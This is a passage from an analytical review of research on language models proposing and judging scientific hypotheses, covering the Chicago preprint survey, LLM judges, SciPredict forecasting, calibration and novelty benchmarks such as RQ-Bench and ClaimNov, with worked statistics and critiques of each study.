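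Most ideas made the program worse. On the mathematics task, ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% for the three models tested, below the unmodified program's 48%. This agrees with the Stanford finding that plausible ideas often fail. But a high failure rate matters much less when ideas are easy to test, because the system can discard the failures and build on the rest. With the same number of attempts, GPT-5 did significantly better when it could learn from earlier results than when it just produced more ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over many rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet soon levelled off.

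The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well. Its average score rose, but its best ideas, which matter more for discovery, did not improve because it learned to repeat safe ones. On the training-time task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 by the end.

The team did not test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data. This kind of automated scoring also needs a task where progress can be measured by a single agreed number. Ding and colleagues examined nine research systems that propose, test and revise without human help, and found that none of those built on language models had an externally validated check inside that loop.

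## Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own papers: the Chicago survey

The Stanford researchers could test only 43 ideas because each one took so long. Bao and colleagues at the University of Chicago covered far more ideas, in many more fields, by having scientists rate ideas instead of testing them. They started with 121,640 preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. Language models proposed hypotheses about the puzzle behind each paper, and the team emailed a selection of these hypotheses to the scientists who wrote it. The scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

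### From a preprint to five ideas

The preprints all appeared after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. The team left out arXiv, the main preprint server for computing and mathematics, because most of its papers do not test hypotheses in the usual sense and because developers often train models on its full text. They also searched a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found no real matches with the preprints. This is only partly reassuring, since OpenAI and Google trained their models on different data.

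OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the hypotheses from each paper and turned the introduction into a short factual context and a puzzle. In one example, about small loans to people on low incomes, the context is that many lenders lend to groups in which every member is responsible if one defaults, and that such groups have often repaid more reliably than individual borrowers. The puzzle is why the groups repay more reliably. The human hypothesis is that members monitor one another and punish those who don't pay.

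The context must not contain a paraphrase of the hypothesis. The team had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 hypotheses 20 times each, then compared each version with the original using cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and is 1 when the summaries match. A threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings, so the team discarded any context or puzzle containing a sentence whose similarity to the hypothesis was above 0.82. This filter does not catch hints. In the loan context, for example, everyone is responsible for a default, which already suggests that members have a reason to watch each other.

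The team gave the contexts and puzzles to 26 models, consisting of 19 chat models that answered without reasoning first, five reasoning models and two agents that search the web. They then picked five ideas per paper that differed as much as possible in meaning, with at least two from the chat models and at least two from the reasoning models and agents. Before rating, scientists had to pass a short quiz in which, for example, they chose whether it is more probable that exercise protects the heart or that two litres of soda a day improves memory. The scientists rated each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability. After seeing all five, they rated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper.

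### Similar ideas from different models

The chat models' ideas for a given paper resembled one another more closely than any model's ideas resembled the human hypothesis. Reasoning models differed more, both from each other and from the chat models. Bao and colleagues also plotted the ideas on a map, where those from reasoning models took up significantly more space (p = 0.010 in two dimensions and 0.018 in three). Such maps distort distances, so the direct comparison of similarity is better evidence.

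It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference, because four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI and the chat group included several very small models. Bisht and colleagues found a similar overlap among 12 leading models. They attribute it to the training stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, because raters tend to prefer familiar answers.

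The experiment may have produced some of the similarity, since every model received the same context. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models sets of eight papers to read before proposing ideas about machine learning. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas from models given no papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of their five methods of choosing papers produced ideas that were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those from models given no papers.

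The survey also lacks a human comparison on this point. Each paper supplies only one team's hypotheses, so nobody knows how similar the answers would be if ten scientists from the same field received the same puzzle. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the distribution of models' ideas with the distribution of ideas in human papers.

### The missing null hypotheses

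A null hypothesis is the claim that something makes no difference or that two things are unrelated, for example that farm fertiliser has no effect on which lakes turn green. If that is true, a lake scientist who knew it could avoid spending a summer studying fertiliser.

The Chicago team trained a program to recognise null hypotheses and ran it on the hypotheses from scientists and models. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including the agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often (p < 0.001).

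Bao and colleagues think the cause is the literature that models learn from. Scientists often leave failed results in a drawer, and journals publish few of them. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) expresses the resulting distortion as a gap:

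Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

If papers present 92% of published hypotheses as successful but only 36% are true, the gap is 56 percentage points. A model trained on those papers will predict that hypotheses succeed far more often than they do. Unpublished failures can be useful training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning program trained on failed attempts to make crystals chose conditions for new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

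The wording of the prompt offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the shortage. The team asked the models for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". Null results are hard to publish, so this request probably steered the models away from proposing them. Models can write null hypotheses, since o3-mini wrote the 1,000 that the team used to train its detector. The paper's title suggests that models lack the imagination to propose a null, but the survey shows only what they do by default when asked for publishable ideas.

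The human hypotheses also came from finished papers, so a scientist who found no effect could have framed the hypothesis to fit that result before posting the preprint. The models had no access to results.

The detector is another weak point. It was 99.5% accurate on invented examples, half of which were null hypotheses. If only 10 of 1,000 real hypotheses were null and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, about 5 of the 15 it flagged would be mistakes. The true error rate on real text could be higher or lower. Errors of this size would matter little if they were equally common in human and machine writing, but the team manually checked only generated hypotheses.

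### What the scientists preferred

To see what made scientists want to pursue an idea, the team compared ideas rated by the same person, so generous and harsh raters would not distort the result. The table shows how much willingness to study an idea changes, on the nine-point scale, when one quality changes and the others stay the same. The last row is the published coefficient of 1.28 multiplied by 0.2.

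| Change in the idea | Change in willingness |
|---|---|
| One point more probable | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| Similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis up by 0.2 | +0.26 |

Probability counted for more than twice as much as novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists avoid risk, particularly in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment is expensive. They also call similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis the strongest influence. That ranking depends on the units, because the effect of 1.28 is for a change from no similarity to a perfect match, which hardly ever happens. A more realistic increase of 0.2 in similarity has less effect than one extra point of probability.

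An increase of 0.2 in similarity went with ratings about 0.7 points higher for probability, 0.5 higher for feasibility and 0.6 lower for novelty. This looks like a bias towards one's own ideas, but the scientists may also have been using what they knew. They had already finished their studies, so if the data supported their hypothesis, they were right to rate a similar idea as more probable.

Ratings differed modestly between fields. Scientists in medicine were the most willing to pursue the models' ideas, about 0.23 points above social scientists. Social scientists also gave the ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The team suggests that models do worst in fields where researchers disagree about the basic questions, since there is no consensus to imitate. But nobody rated any human ideas, so social scientists may just be harsher raters. The scientists also knew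 that the ideas came from AI, unlike the reviewers in the Stanford studies.

Senior scientists rated the quality of the ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but were less willing to pursue them. The overall effect was small, with the most cited scientist in a field an estimated 0.16 points less willing than the least cited. When the team estimated the effect for each field separately, it was about 0.51 points in social science, 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology.

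### Automated judges

The survey collected enough ratings for the team to check whether LLM judges would give similar ones. They gave three models the same instructions and scale as the scientists. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, did best, but no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The judges' ratings stayed near the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores where appropriate increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

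The team also measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge and the scientist prefer the same idea in a pair. Suppose the scientist who wrote the loan paper rates five ideas 7, 4, 4, 6 and 3 for novelty, and a judge rates them 6, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The team compares each idea with the next one on the list.

| Ideas compared | Scientist's ratings | Judge's ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
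| 1 and 2 | 7 and 4 | 6 and 5 | Correct |
| 2 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 6 | Dropped, because the scientist had no preference |
| 3 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 6 and 6 | Wrong, because the judge had no preference |
| 4 and 5 | 6 and 3 | 6 and 7 | Wrong |

The judge got one of three pairs right, so its accuracy is 33%. Guessing would average 50%, but a judge that often gives two ideas the same rating can do worse. This happened to all three judges on 5,000 real pairs. Their accuracy rose when the team instead asked them which of the two ideas was better.

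| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Rates each idea | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Picks one of two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Rates each idea | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Picks one of two | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rates each idea | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Picks one of two | 53% | 58% | 60% |
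| Chicago model, biology pairs only | Rates each idea | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Bao and colleagues compare these figures with the 61% agreement between human reviewers and conclude that existing judges fall short. But on novelty and probability, o4-mini matched the human figure when it had to choose between two ideas. Bao and colleagues consider these choices unreliable because they change with the order of the ideas and with whether the model has to pick the better or the worse one. This is a weakness, but an examiner could reduce it by asking about each pair in both orders, as ResearchBench does.

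The Chicago model in the last row is Qwen3-14B, which the team trained on the scientists' ratings. It gives each idea a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the chance that the scientist prefers idea a to idea b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

A gap of zero between the two scores gives 50%, and a gap of 0.8 gives 69%. Training widened the gap in favor of the idea the scientist preferred, and widened it more when the scientist's two ratings were further apart. The social science version reached 64% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. A version trained only on chemistry, with much less data, got 48% on feasibility, slightly worse than guessing.

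The 61% baseline is a low bar for this model. It comes from conference reviews in which the two scores treated as one reviewer's "preference" usually come from different people, because the data match reviewers only by their position on each paper's list. The team describes the figure as a floor that any reliable model should clear. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) provides a more demanding comparison, finding that co-authors who ranked two of their joint papers agreed 68% of the time. The biology model is at about that level, although ranking finished papers is a different task from ranking new ideas.

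The model also sees the scientist's own hypotheses, so it could predict many of the ratings just by measuring how similar each idea is to them. It may therefore have learned the scientists' biases along with their expertise, and it could predict their ratings accurately while still being wrong about the science.

### Whether authors are good judges

Bao and colleagues chose authors as raters because authors are the best informed about ideas that extend their own work, and the most motivated to judge them well. Data from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, give this some support. In 2023, ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that the rankings of 1,342 authors predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors and reviewers often disagreed. According to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), reviewers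 scored the author's lowest-ranked paper at least as high as the highest-ranked one in 42.2% of cases.

But those authors were comparing their own papers. In the Chicago survey, scientists judged a machine's suggestions about a problem they had already worked on, and may have felt some rivalry. They may also have known about unpublished failed attempts, which would make them better judges than outsiders.

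Only 6% of the 112,101 invited scientists took part, and 5,259 of those participants supplied the ratings. The team found no evidence that respondents differed from the others in age, publications, citations or past work involving AI, and their subjects closely matched those of the whole collection. Giving more weight to the kinds of scientist who rarely responded barely changed the results, with the effect of probability, for example, going from 0.314 to 0.315. None of these checks covers opinions about AI, which could easily affect who agrees to spend 15 minutes rating its ideas. The team says it wanted a wide range of views, and it received both hostile and enthusiastic emails.

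Choosing the five most distinct ideas made them easier to tell apart, but it also favoured unusual ones. If many models proposed peer pressure for the loan puzzle, the scientist would probably see that idea once, next to four less common explanations. The average ratings may therefore overstate how novel, and understate how probable, the ideas from a single model would be. The selection should matter less for the findings about similarity and null hypotheses if those drew on all the ideas.

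The newest models in the survey date from 2025, so the ratings are a poor guide to the quality of ideas from current models. Progress since then may not be uniform. Wang and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 versions of four families of open models. When given no papers to read, the newer versions produced slightly more varied ideas, but a model judge rated the ideas' quality 0.34 points lower out of ten. Qwen's ideas became more varied, while Nemotron's became less varied.

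The paper's one declared competing interest is that James Evans, one of its two lead authors, is affiliated with Google. Google made five of the 26 models and one of the three judges. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Google's judge was the least accurate of the three at rating ideas.

### From the survey to the whole literature

A later version of the paper claims more broadly that AI is making human knowledge less varied and less likely to include null results. It examines 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers with no null claims rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. In medicine, AI at first widened the range of research and later narrowed it.

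The team's method of detecting AI research comes from an earlier study that Evans also worked on, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). According to Bisht and colleagues' summary of its later results, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrinks by 4.63%. The method uses titles and abstracts to identify papers that use AI or are about it, so it would miss a paper by a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a hypothesis but never mentioned it.

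The change after ChatGPT's release may have had another cause, since medical publishing was also recovering from the pandemic at the time. Even if chatbots did cause it, they may have affected how scientists write more than what they study. For example, a chatbot editing an abstract could remove a sentence reporting a null result.

Bao and colleagues use a simulation to explain how AI might do harm while speeding up research. Many studies estimate the same quantity, and the expected error of their combined estimate is:

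error = B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Here B is a bias that all the studies share, σ² is the random error of one study, ρ is the share of that error the studies have in common, and n is the number of studies. Adding studies reduces only the last term. In the simulation, full automation raises n from 3 to 30 but also raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.20, because everyone uses similar models. The 30 studies are equivalent to only about 4.4 independent ones, compared with 2.9 for the original three.

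Missing null results add to the bias, because leaving out low estimates raises the published average. The simulation assumes that human research suppresses 90% of the lower half of possible results and that fully automated research suppresses 98%. Its measure of net knowledge, which is one minus the average error, is 0.47 under full automation and would be 0.76 if nobody suppressed null results.

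The simulation shows what would happen if AI made researchers' errors more alike, but the survey did not measure whether AI has this effect. The link to null hypotheses is also indirect. The survey counted how often models proposed them, while the simulation depends on how often scientists leave null results unpublished. A scientist could test a model's confident prediction, find no effect and publish the null result.

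## Predicting whether an experiment or hypothesis will hold: SciPredict

Models write hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them. If a model gives the lake scientist 50 explanations for the green lakes, most are probably wrong, and the scientist has money for only one experiment this summer. A model that could tell which explanations would hold could choose from its own list. Forecasting results therefore tests critical evaluation, and each forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. The scientists in the Chicago survey also rated how probable each idea was, but nobody ran the experiments to check.

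Examiners can test prediction without waiting for new experiments by hiding the result of a recent paper, as ProjectionBench does. BrainBench, an early test of this kind from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, pairs a real abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy whose result has been changed, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The model or expert has to pick the original. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a follow-up that used answers from 171 neuroscientists, reports that models beat the experts by a large margin.

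BrainBench gives a model much more help than the lake scientist gets, because it supplies two finished abstracts that each contain a complete result. The model only has to recognise the more plausible one, and it might do so partly from the wording.

### How SciPredict works

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help in *SciPredict*. They work mainly at the AI data company Scale AI, and they hired specialists to write 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments come from papers first published online after 31 March 2025. The project cost $336,000 and took experts 7,380 hours.

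Each question describes the setup and the measurements but leaves out the results. About 40% are multiple choice. One asks whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys tolerate company better and which solve more food puzzles; the correct answer is brown for both. Another 32% ask for an answer in words, which an LLM judge checks against a rubric. The rubric for a question about dopamine and fear in mice has seven items, including that one of the four treatments makes no reliable difference. The remaining 28% ask for a number. One asks for the difference in a tissue score after eight weeks between injured rat tendons treated with a plain gel and those treated with a gel containing a drug. Any answer from 4 to 6 points counts as correct.

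Models answered with web search turned off because the papers are online. They answered once with only the description and once with background facts the specialists had chosen. A separate group of experts did the same.

| | Correct, without background | Correct, with background | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 3.3 |
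| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 3.6 |
| Human experts | 20.3% | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| o3 | 17.9% | 22.1% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 16.6% | 20.3% | 4.7 |

The confidence ratings are from the runs without background. The models' scores in the first column are a poor guide to current models. They are also the latest on Scale Labs' *SciPredict* leaderboard, but the newest models there date from December 2025, and Scale Labs' online overview of leaderboards did not list SciPredict in October 2026.

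The scores are also low for everyone. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13%. The best model scored about twice that.

Some of the difficulty comes from having to predict precise numbers, which has little to do with judging hypotheses. In one question, the model must predict how many decibels a particular optical device will drift in 16 minutes, and only answers from 7.2 to 8.8 count as correct. The paper gave no margin of error, so the question's writer allowed 10% either way. A lake scientist deciding whether to buy pumps needs to know whether oxygen will clear the lakes, but usually doesn't need to know the phosphorus level to within 10%.

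The human score also needs caution, because the experts may not all have been well matched to their questions. Three-quarters of them had doctorates, and Sehwag and colleagues say each one answered questions in their own research area. But their list of the experts' specialities includes zoology for the quantum physics questions. Experts got 26% right in physics and 9% in chemistry, and closer matching might have raised both figures.

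Background facts improved the models' accuracy by about three points on average. Some of that gain may come from facts that give away part of the answer, as with ResearchBench's background surveys. The facts for the monkey question mention that the brown capuchins' group shows "notable social tolerance", which is half the answer. Most models did worse when they wrote their own background first than when they had none. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 20% to 15%.

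### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should come true. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which put 500 forecasting questions to models, includes a simple measure of this:

gap = average confidence − share correct

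A model that is 80% confident in each of ten predictions and gets six right has a gap of 0.2 between its confidence and its accuracy, so it is overconfident. A forecaster can have a gap of zero and still not be useful. One that gave every prediction 20% confidence and was right 20% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores couldn't help anyone choose between two predictions.

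SciPredict collected ratings from one to five instead of percentages, so it can show only whether accuracy rises with the rating. Besides confidence, models and experts rated feasibility, meaning how far someone could predict the result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest feasibility rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

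This difference matters more than the similar overall scores. Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 experiments and an expert rates ten of them as fully predictable. The expert will be right about roughly eight of those ten, so the laboratory could sensibly put them off and spend its money on the others. A model will be right about only two or so of the ten it rates as most predictable, so its ratings don't help the laboratory decide where to spend the money. The expert's advantage covers a limited number of cases, because experts who were right on 20% of the questions overall can have given the top rating to at most about a quarter of them.

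The models were more accurate on the questions that experts had rated as feasible. So some questions were easier for the models, but the models' own ratings did not predict which ones.

One published example makes me less sure how much foresight the experts had. The expert rated a question about particle collisions as very feasible, gave the value from an earlier run of the same experiment, and cited the figure it came from. The answer fell just inside the accepted range. If experts could consult papers while the models had no web access, part of their good calibration may come from knowing when they had found a similar measurement.

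### Business hypotheses and base rates

Accuracy can also mislead when most of the hypotheses in a test are true. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. *AI gets a D*, a press release from Washington State University, which led the study, describes these as free, commonly available tools, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of either year.

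GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall. On hypotheses that the articles did not support, it was right only 16.4% of the time. Both figures can be correct because journals mostly publish hypotheses that worked. If s is the share of supported hypotheses and a is the model's accuracy on them, then

0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Cicek and colleagues do not report s. Even if the model got every supported hypothesis right (a = 1), s would have to be 0.76, so at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. If the true share was 80%, a comes to 0.96 and the answers look roughly like this:

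| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 551 | 24 | 575 |
| Not supported | 120 | 24 | 144 |

The model is right on 575 of 719 hypotheses (80%), and a program that always answered "true" would do equally well. When the model answers "true", it is right 82% of the time, only slightly above the 80% of all hypotheses that are supported. Its rare "false" answers are more useful, because half of those hypotheses are unsupported, compared with a fifth of the whole set.

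Suppose the same model judges a list of new ideas, only one in five of which is true. If its accuracy on true hypotheses and on false ones stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.164, or about 32%. The lake scientist's situation is more like this one than like judging a set of published hypotheses.

Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for lucky guesses and get 60%, but they assume a guesser would be right half the time. In the example above, a guesser who answered "true" as often as the model did would be right 76% of the time. The same adjustment would then give about 17%.

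They also criticise the model for inconsistency, since it got all ten attempts right for only 73% of the hypotheses. But it got all ten wrong for another 14%, so it gave the same answer every time for 87%. Its larger problem was that it consistently tended to agree with the hypotheses. A hypothesis marked as unsupported in the answer key is also not necessarily false, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

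Stronger models sometimes lean towards "false". *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models evidence about claims, half of which were supported. The frontier models distinguished supported from unsupported claims better than chance, but the probabilities they gave were too low. Telling them that half the claims were true improved the probabilities somewhat but made the models worse at distinguishing the claims.

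### Forecasting experiments on AI

Machine learning experiments are cheaper to check than experiments on lakes, so there are more results to learn from. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether a language model could predict which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, it was right about 52% of the time, even with the same tool.

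Wen and colleagues call 52% no better than guessing, which is slightly unfair. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right method both times, so a model that guessed separately each time would score 25%. But 52% is still a weak result, because a model that picked one method at random for each pair and stuck to it would score 50%.

They also compared the trained system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%), so the lead could easily be smaller or larger on another set. On 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution project, which no model could have read about, the system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later trained small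 models that matched or beat frontier models at a similar task, but it did not measure how much the small models would help someone choose ideas to pursue.

Newer models seem to need less training for this kind of prediction. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. One change added a second classifier and averaged the two sets of predictions, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then predicted each new score from the idea and its code.

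| Model | Direction right | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

R² measures how closely the predicted changes followed the real ones, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect line. Bansal and colleagues convert it into the value of letting a model choose. If the changes follow a bell curve, then

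average gain from the model's top choice = √R² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus the square root is 0.7, so its favourite idea would deliver about 70% of what the best one would. Picking at random would deliver none of it. All five models underestimated large changes, which matters less for choosing, since the order of the ideas can still be right.

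The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to choose from its own list. However, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the program worse, so that the results would spread in both directions. In a real list every idea is meant to help, so I expect the differences to be smaller and harder to predict. Accuracy also varied a lot by task, with Opus reaching an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for dog breeds.

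### Selecting from a model's own hypotheses

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested the whole sequence in November 2026, having a model propose hypotheses and then choose among them. They preregistered their main tests. The hypotheses were about small image-recognition networks whose results are all in a public table, NAS-Bench-201, so anyone can check whether a claim is true. A typical claim is that changing one part of the network helps more when another part is present. It counts as true if the difference is at least two percentage points, in the same direction, on three sets of images. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 (11%) are true.

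79% of Claude Sonnet's claims were true when it wrote only ten, compared with 83% when it drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step. The gain is small partly because Sonnet's claims were already much better than random ones.

Selection did more for a measure that gives extra credit for unexpected truths. Yang and Shi had other Claude models estimate how likely each claim was, adjusted those estimates to fit the table, and calculated

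R = sum of (T − π) over all the claims in a run

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted estimate. A true claim that the other models thought 90% likely adds 0.1, and one they thought 30% likely adds 0.7. A false claim they thought 60% likely subtracts 0.6.

Selection raised R by 1.77 per run. If each run had ten different claims, the rise in accuracy from 79% to 83% accounts for only about 0.4 of that. The other 1.4 or so came from keeping claims to which the other models gave lower probabilities. This could be more useful to a scientist than a few extra points of accuracy, since a list of true but safe claims would not help them much.

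The evidence for this is fairly weak. The same claims recurred across runs, and about ten of them produced most of the gain. After accounting for the repetition, the 90% interval is 0.38 to 3.30. The gain is not statistically significant when measured against Sonnet's own estimates instead of the other models'. The result also comes from one model and one table, which has been public since 2020, so Sonnet's training data may have included information about it.

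How Sonnet chose claims is also unclear. It was instructed to keep claims that it believed but other models would doubt. Yet when Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely the claims were, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped.

Yang and Shi also tried tuning the procedure to raise an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models they tested, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

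## Judging novelty and finding errors: RQ-Bench and SPOT

A model that forecasts experiments well can still waste the lake scientist's summer by recommending a study that somebody has already done or one that relies on a faulty paper. Critical evaluation therefore also includes judging whether an idea is new and finding errors in papers. So far, models have been better at finding errors than at judging novelty.

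### Research questions from real papers

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether LLM judges can tell how new a research question is. They used questions rather than full ideas because judging an idea also means judging its method and likely results. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 highly cited computer-science papers. Papers don't always state their questions outright, so language models reconstructed them from the gaps each paper describes in earlier work and from its contributions. Human judges checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed all of them.

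The tested model is given the earlier papers and writes five questions of its own. The published question is used only for comparison, so a model isn't penalized for writing a different one. Judges score each question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addresses a gap. They see either one question at a time (standalone judging) or the published question and the model's five together (comparative judging). The model wins if its best question outscores the published one.

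The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In standalone judging, both gave GPT-5.5 the win on non-obviousness in 27% of cases. In comparative judging this rose to 49%, while ties fell from 59% to 37%. Having five tries helps the model. If a judge ranked all six questions at random without ties, one of the model's five would come first 83% of the time.

Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the published one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which.

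| Judge | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Published question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed in only 22% to 40%. The second expert preferred the published questions by 28 cases to 19, which could easily be chance, but Gemini's opposite preference, by 41 to 4, could not be. The experts may also have recognised some of the published questions, which came from well-known papers in their own fields. The evidence that experts and LLM judges disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much better the published questions were.

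The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow. In the lake example, a narrow question might be whether one paper's oxygen measurements also hold at a different depth, while a broader one would be where the phosphorus comes from. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect narrowness by measuring how closely each question resembled the earlier papers, but the published questions resembled them more than the models' questions did. Asking the judge, Gemini, to rate narrowness directly worked better. On a scale from 0 to 3 for staying too close to one source, it gave the published questions 0.47 and the models' least narrow questions between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini could evidently detect narrowness, but it did not lower a question's novelty score for it.

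### Calling an idea "not novel"

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared models' judgments of novelty with those of reviewers for a machine-learning conference. It used 1,381 submissions whose reviewers roughly agreed on novelty, and the reviewers' ratings were converted to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). For each submission, the models received a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

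The test set had 15 ideas with a score of 1, meaning not new at all. None of the seven models, which included o3 and GPT-5, gave any of them that score. Yet GPT-5 and o3 raised about 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done.

GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, which Schopf and Färber consider fairly close. But most of the ideas were in the middle of the scale, so a program that always answered 3 would have done slightly better:

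average error = (15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 = 0.86

The models had less information than the reviewers, who read the full papers. The reviewers' ratings also covered significance and the novelty of the experimental results, which a summary of the idea may not convey.

However, models do sometimes reject ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing novelty checks, most of them from systems that generate research ideas. They rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four proposals that looked new, and put the original paper in a list of earlier work. A good check should reject the disguised proposal, then accept it once the original is removed from the list. It should also accept 400 model-written ideas that were absent from earlier work but partly appeared in later papers.

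The table shows four of these checks and ClaimNov, which the team built. All five used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the final judgement.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the Stanford idea study | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
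| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The same model rejected nearly everything or nothing, depending on the instructions and the rule for turning its answer into a verdict. ScholarEval produces a score, and Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off, so its zeros are weak evidence of how well it ranks ideas.

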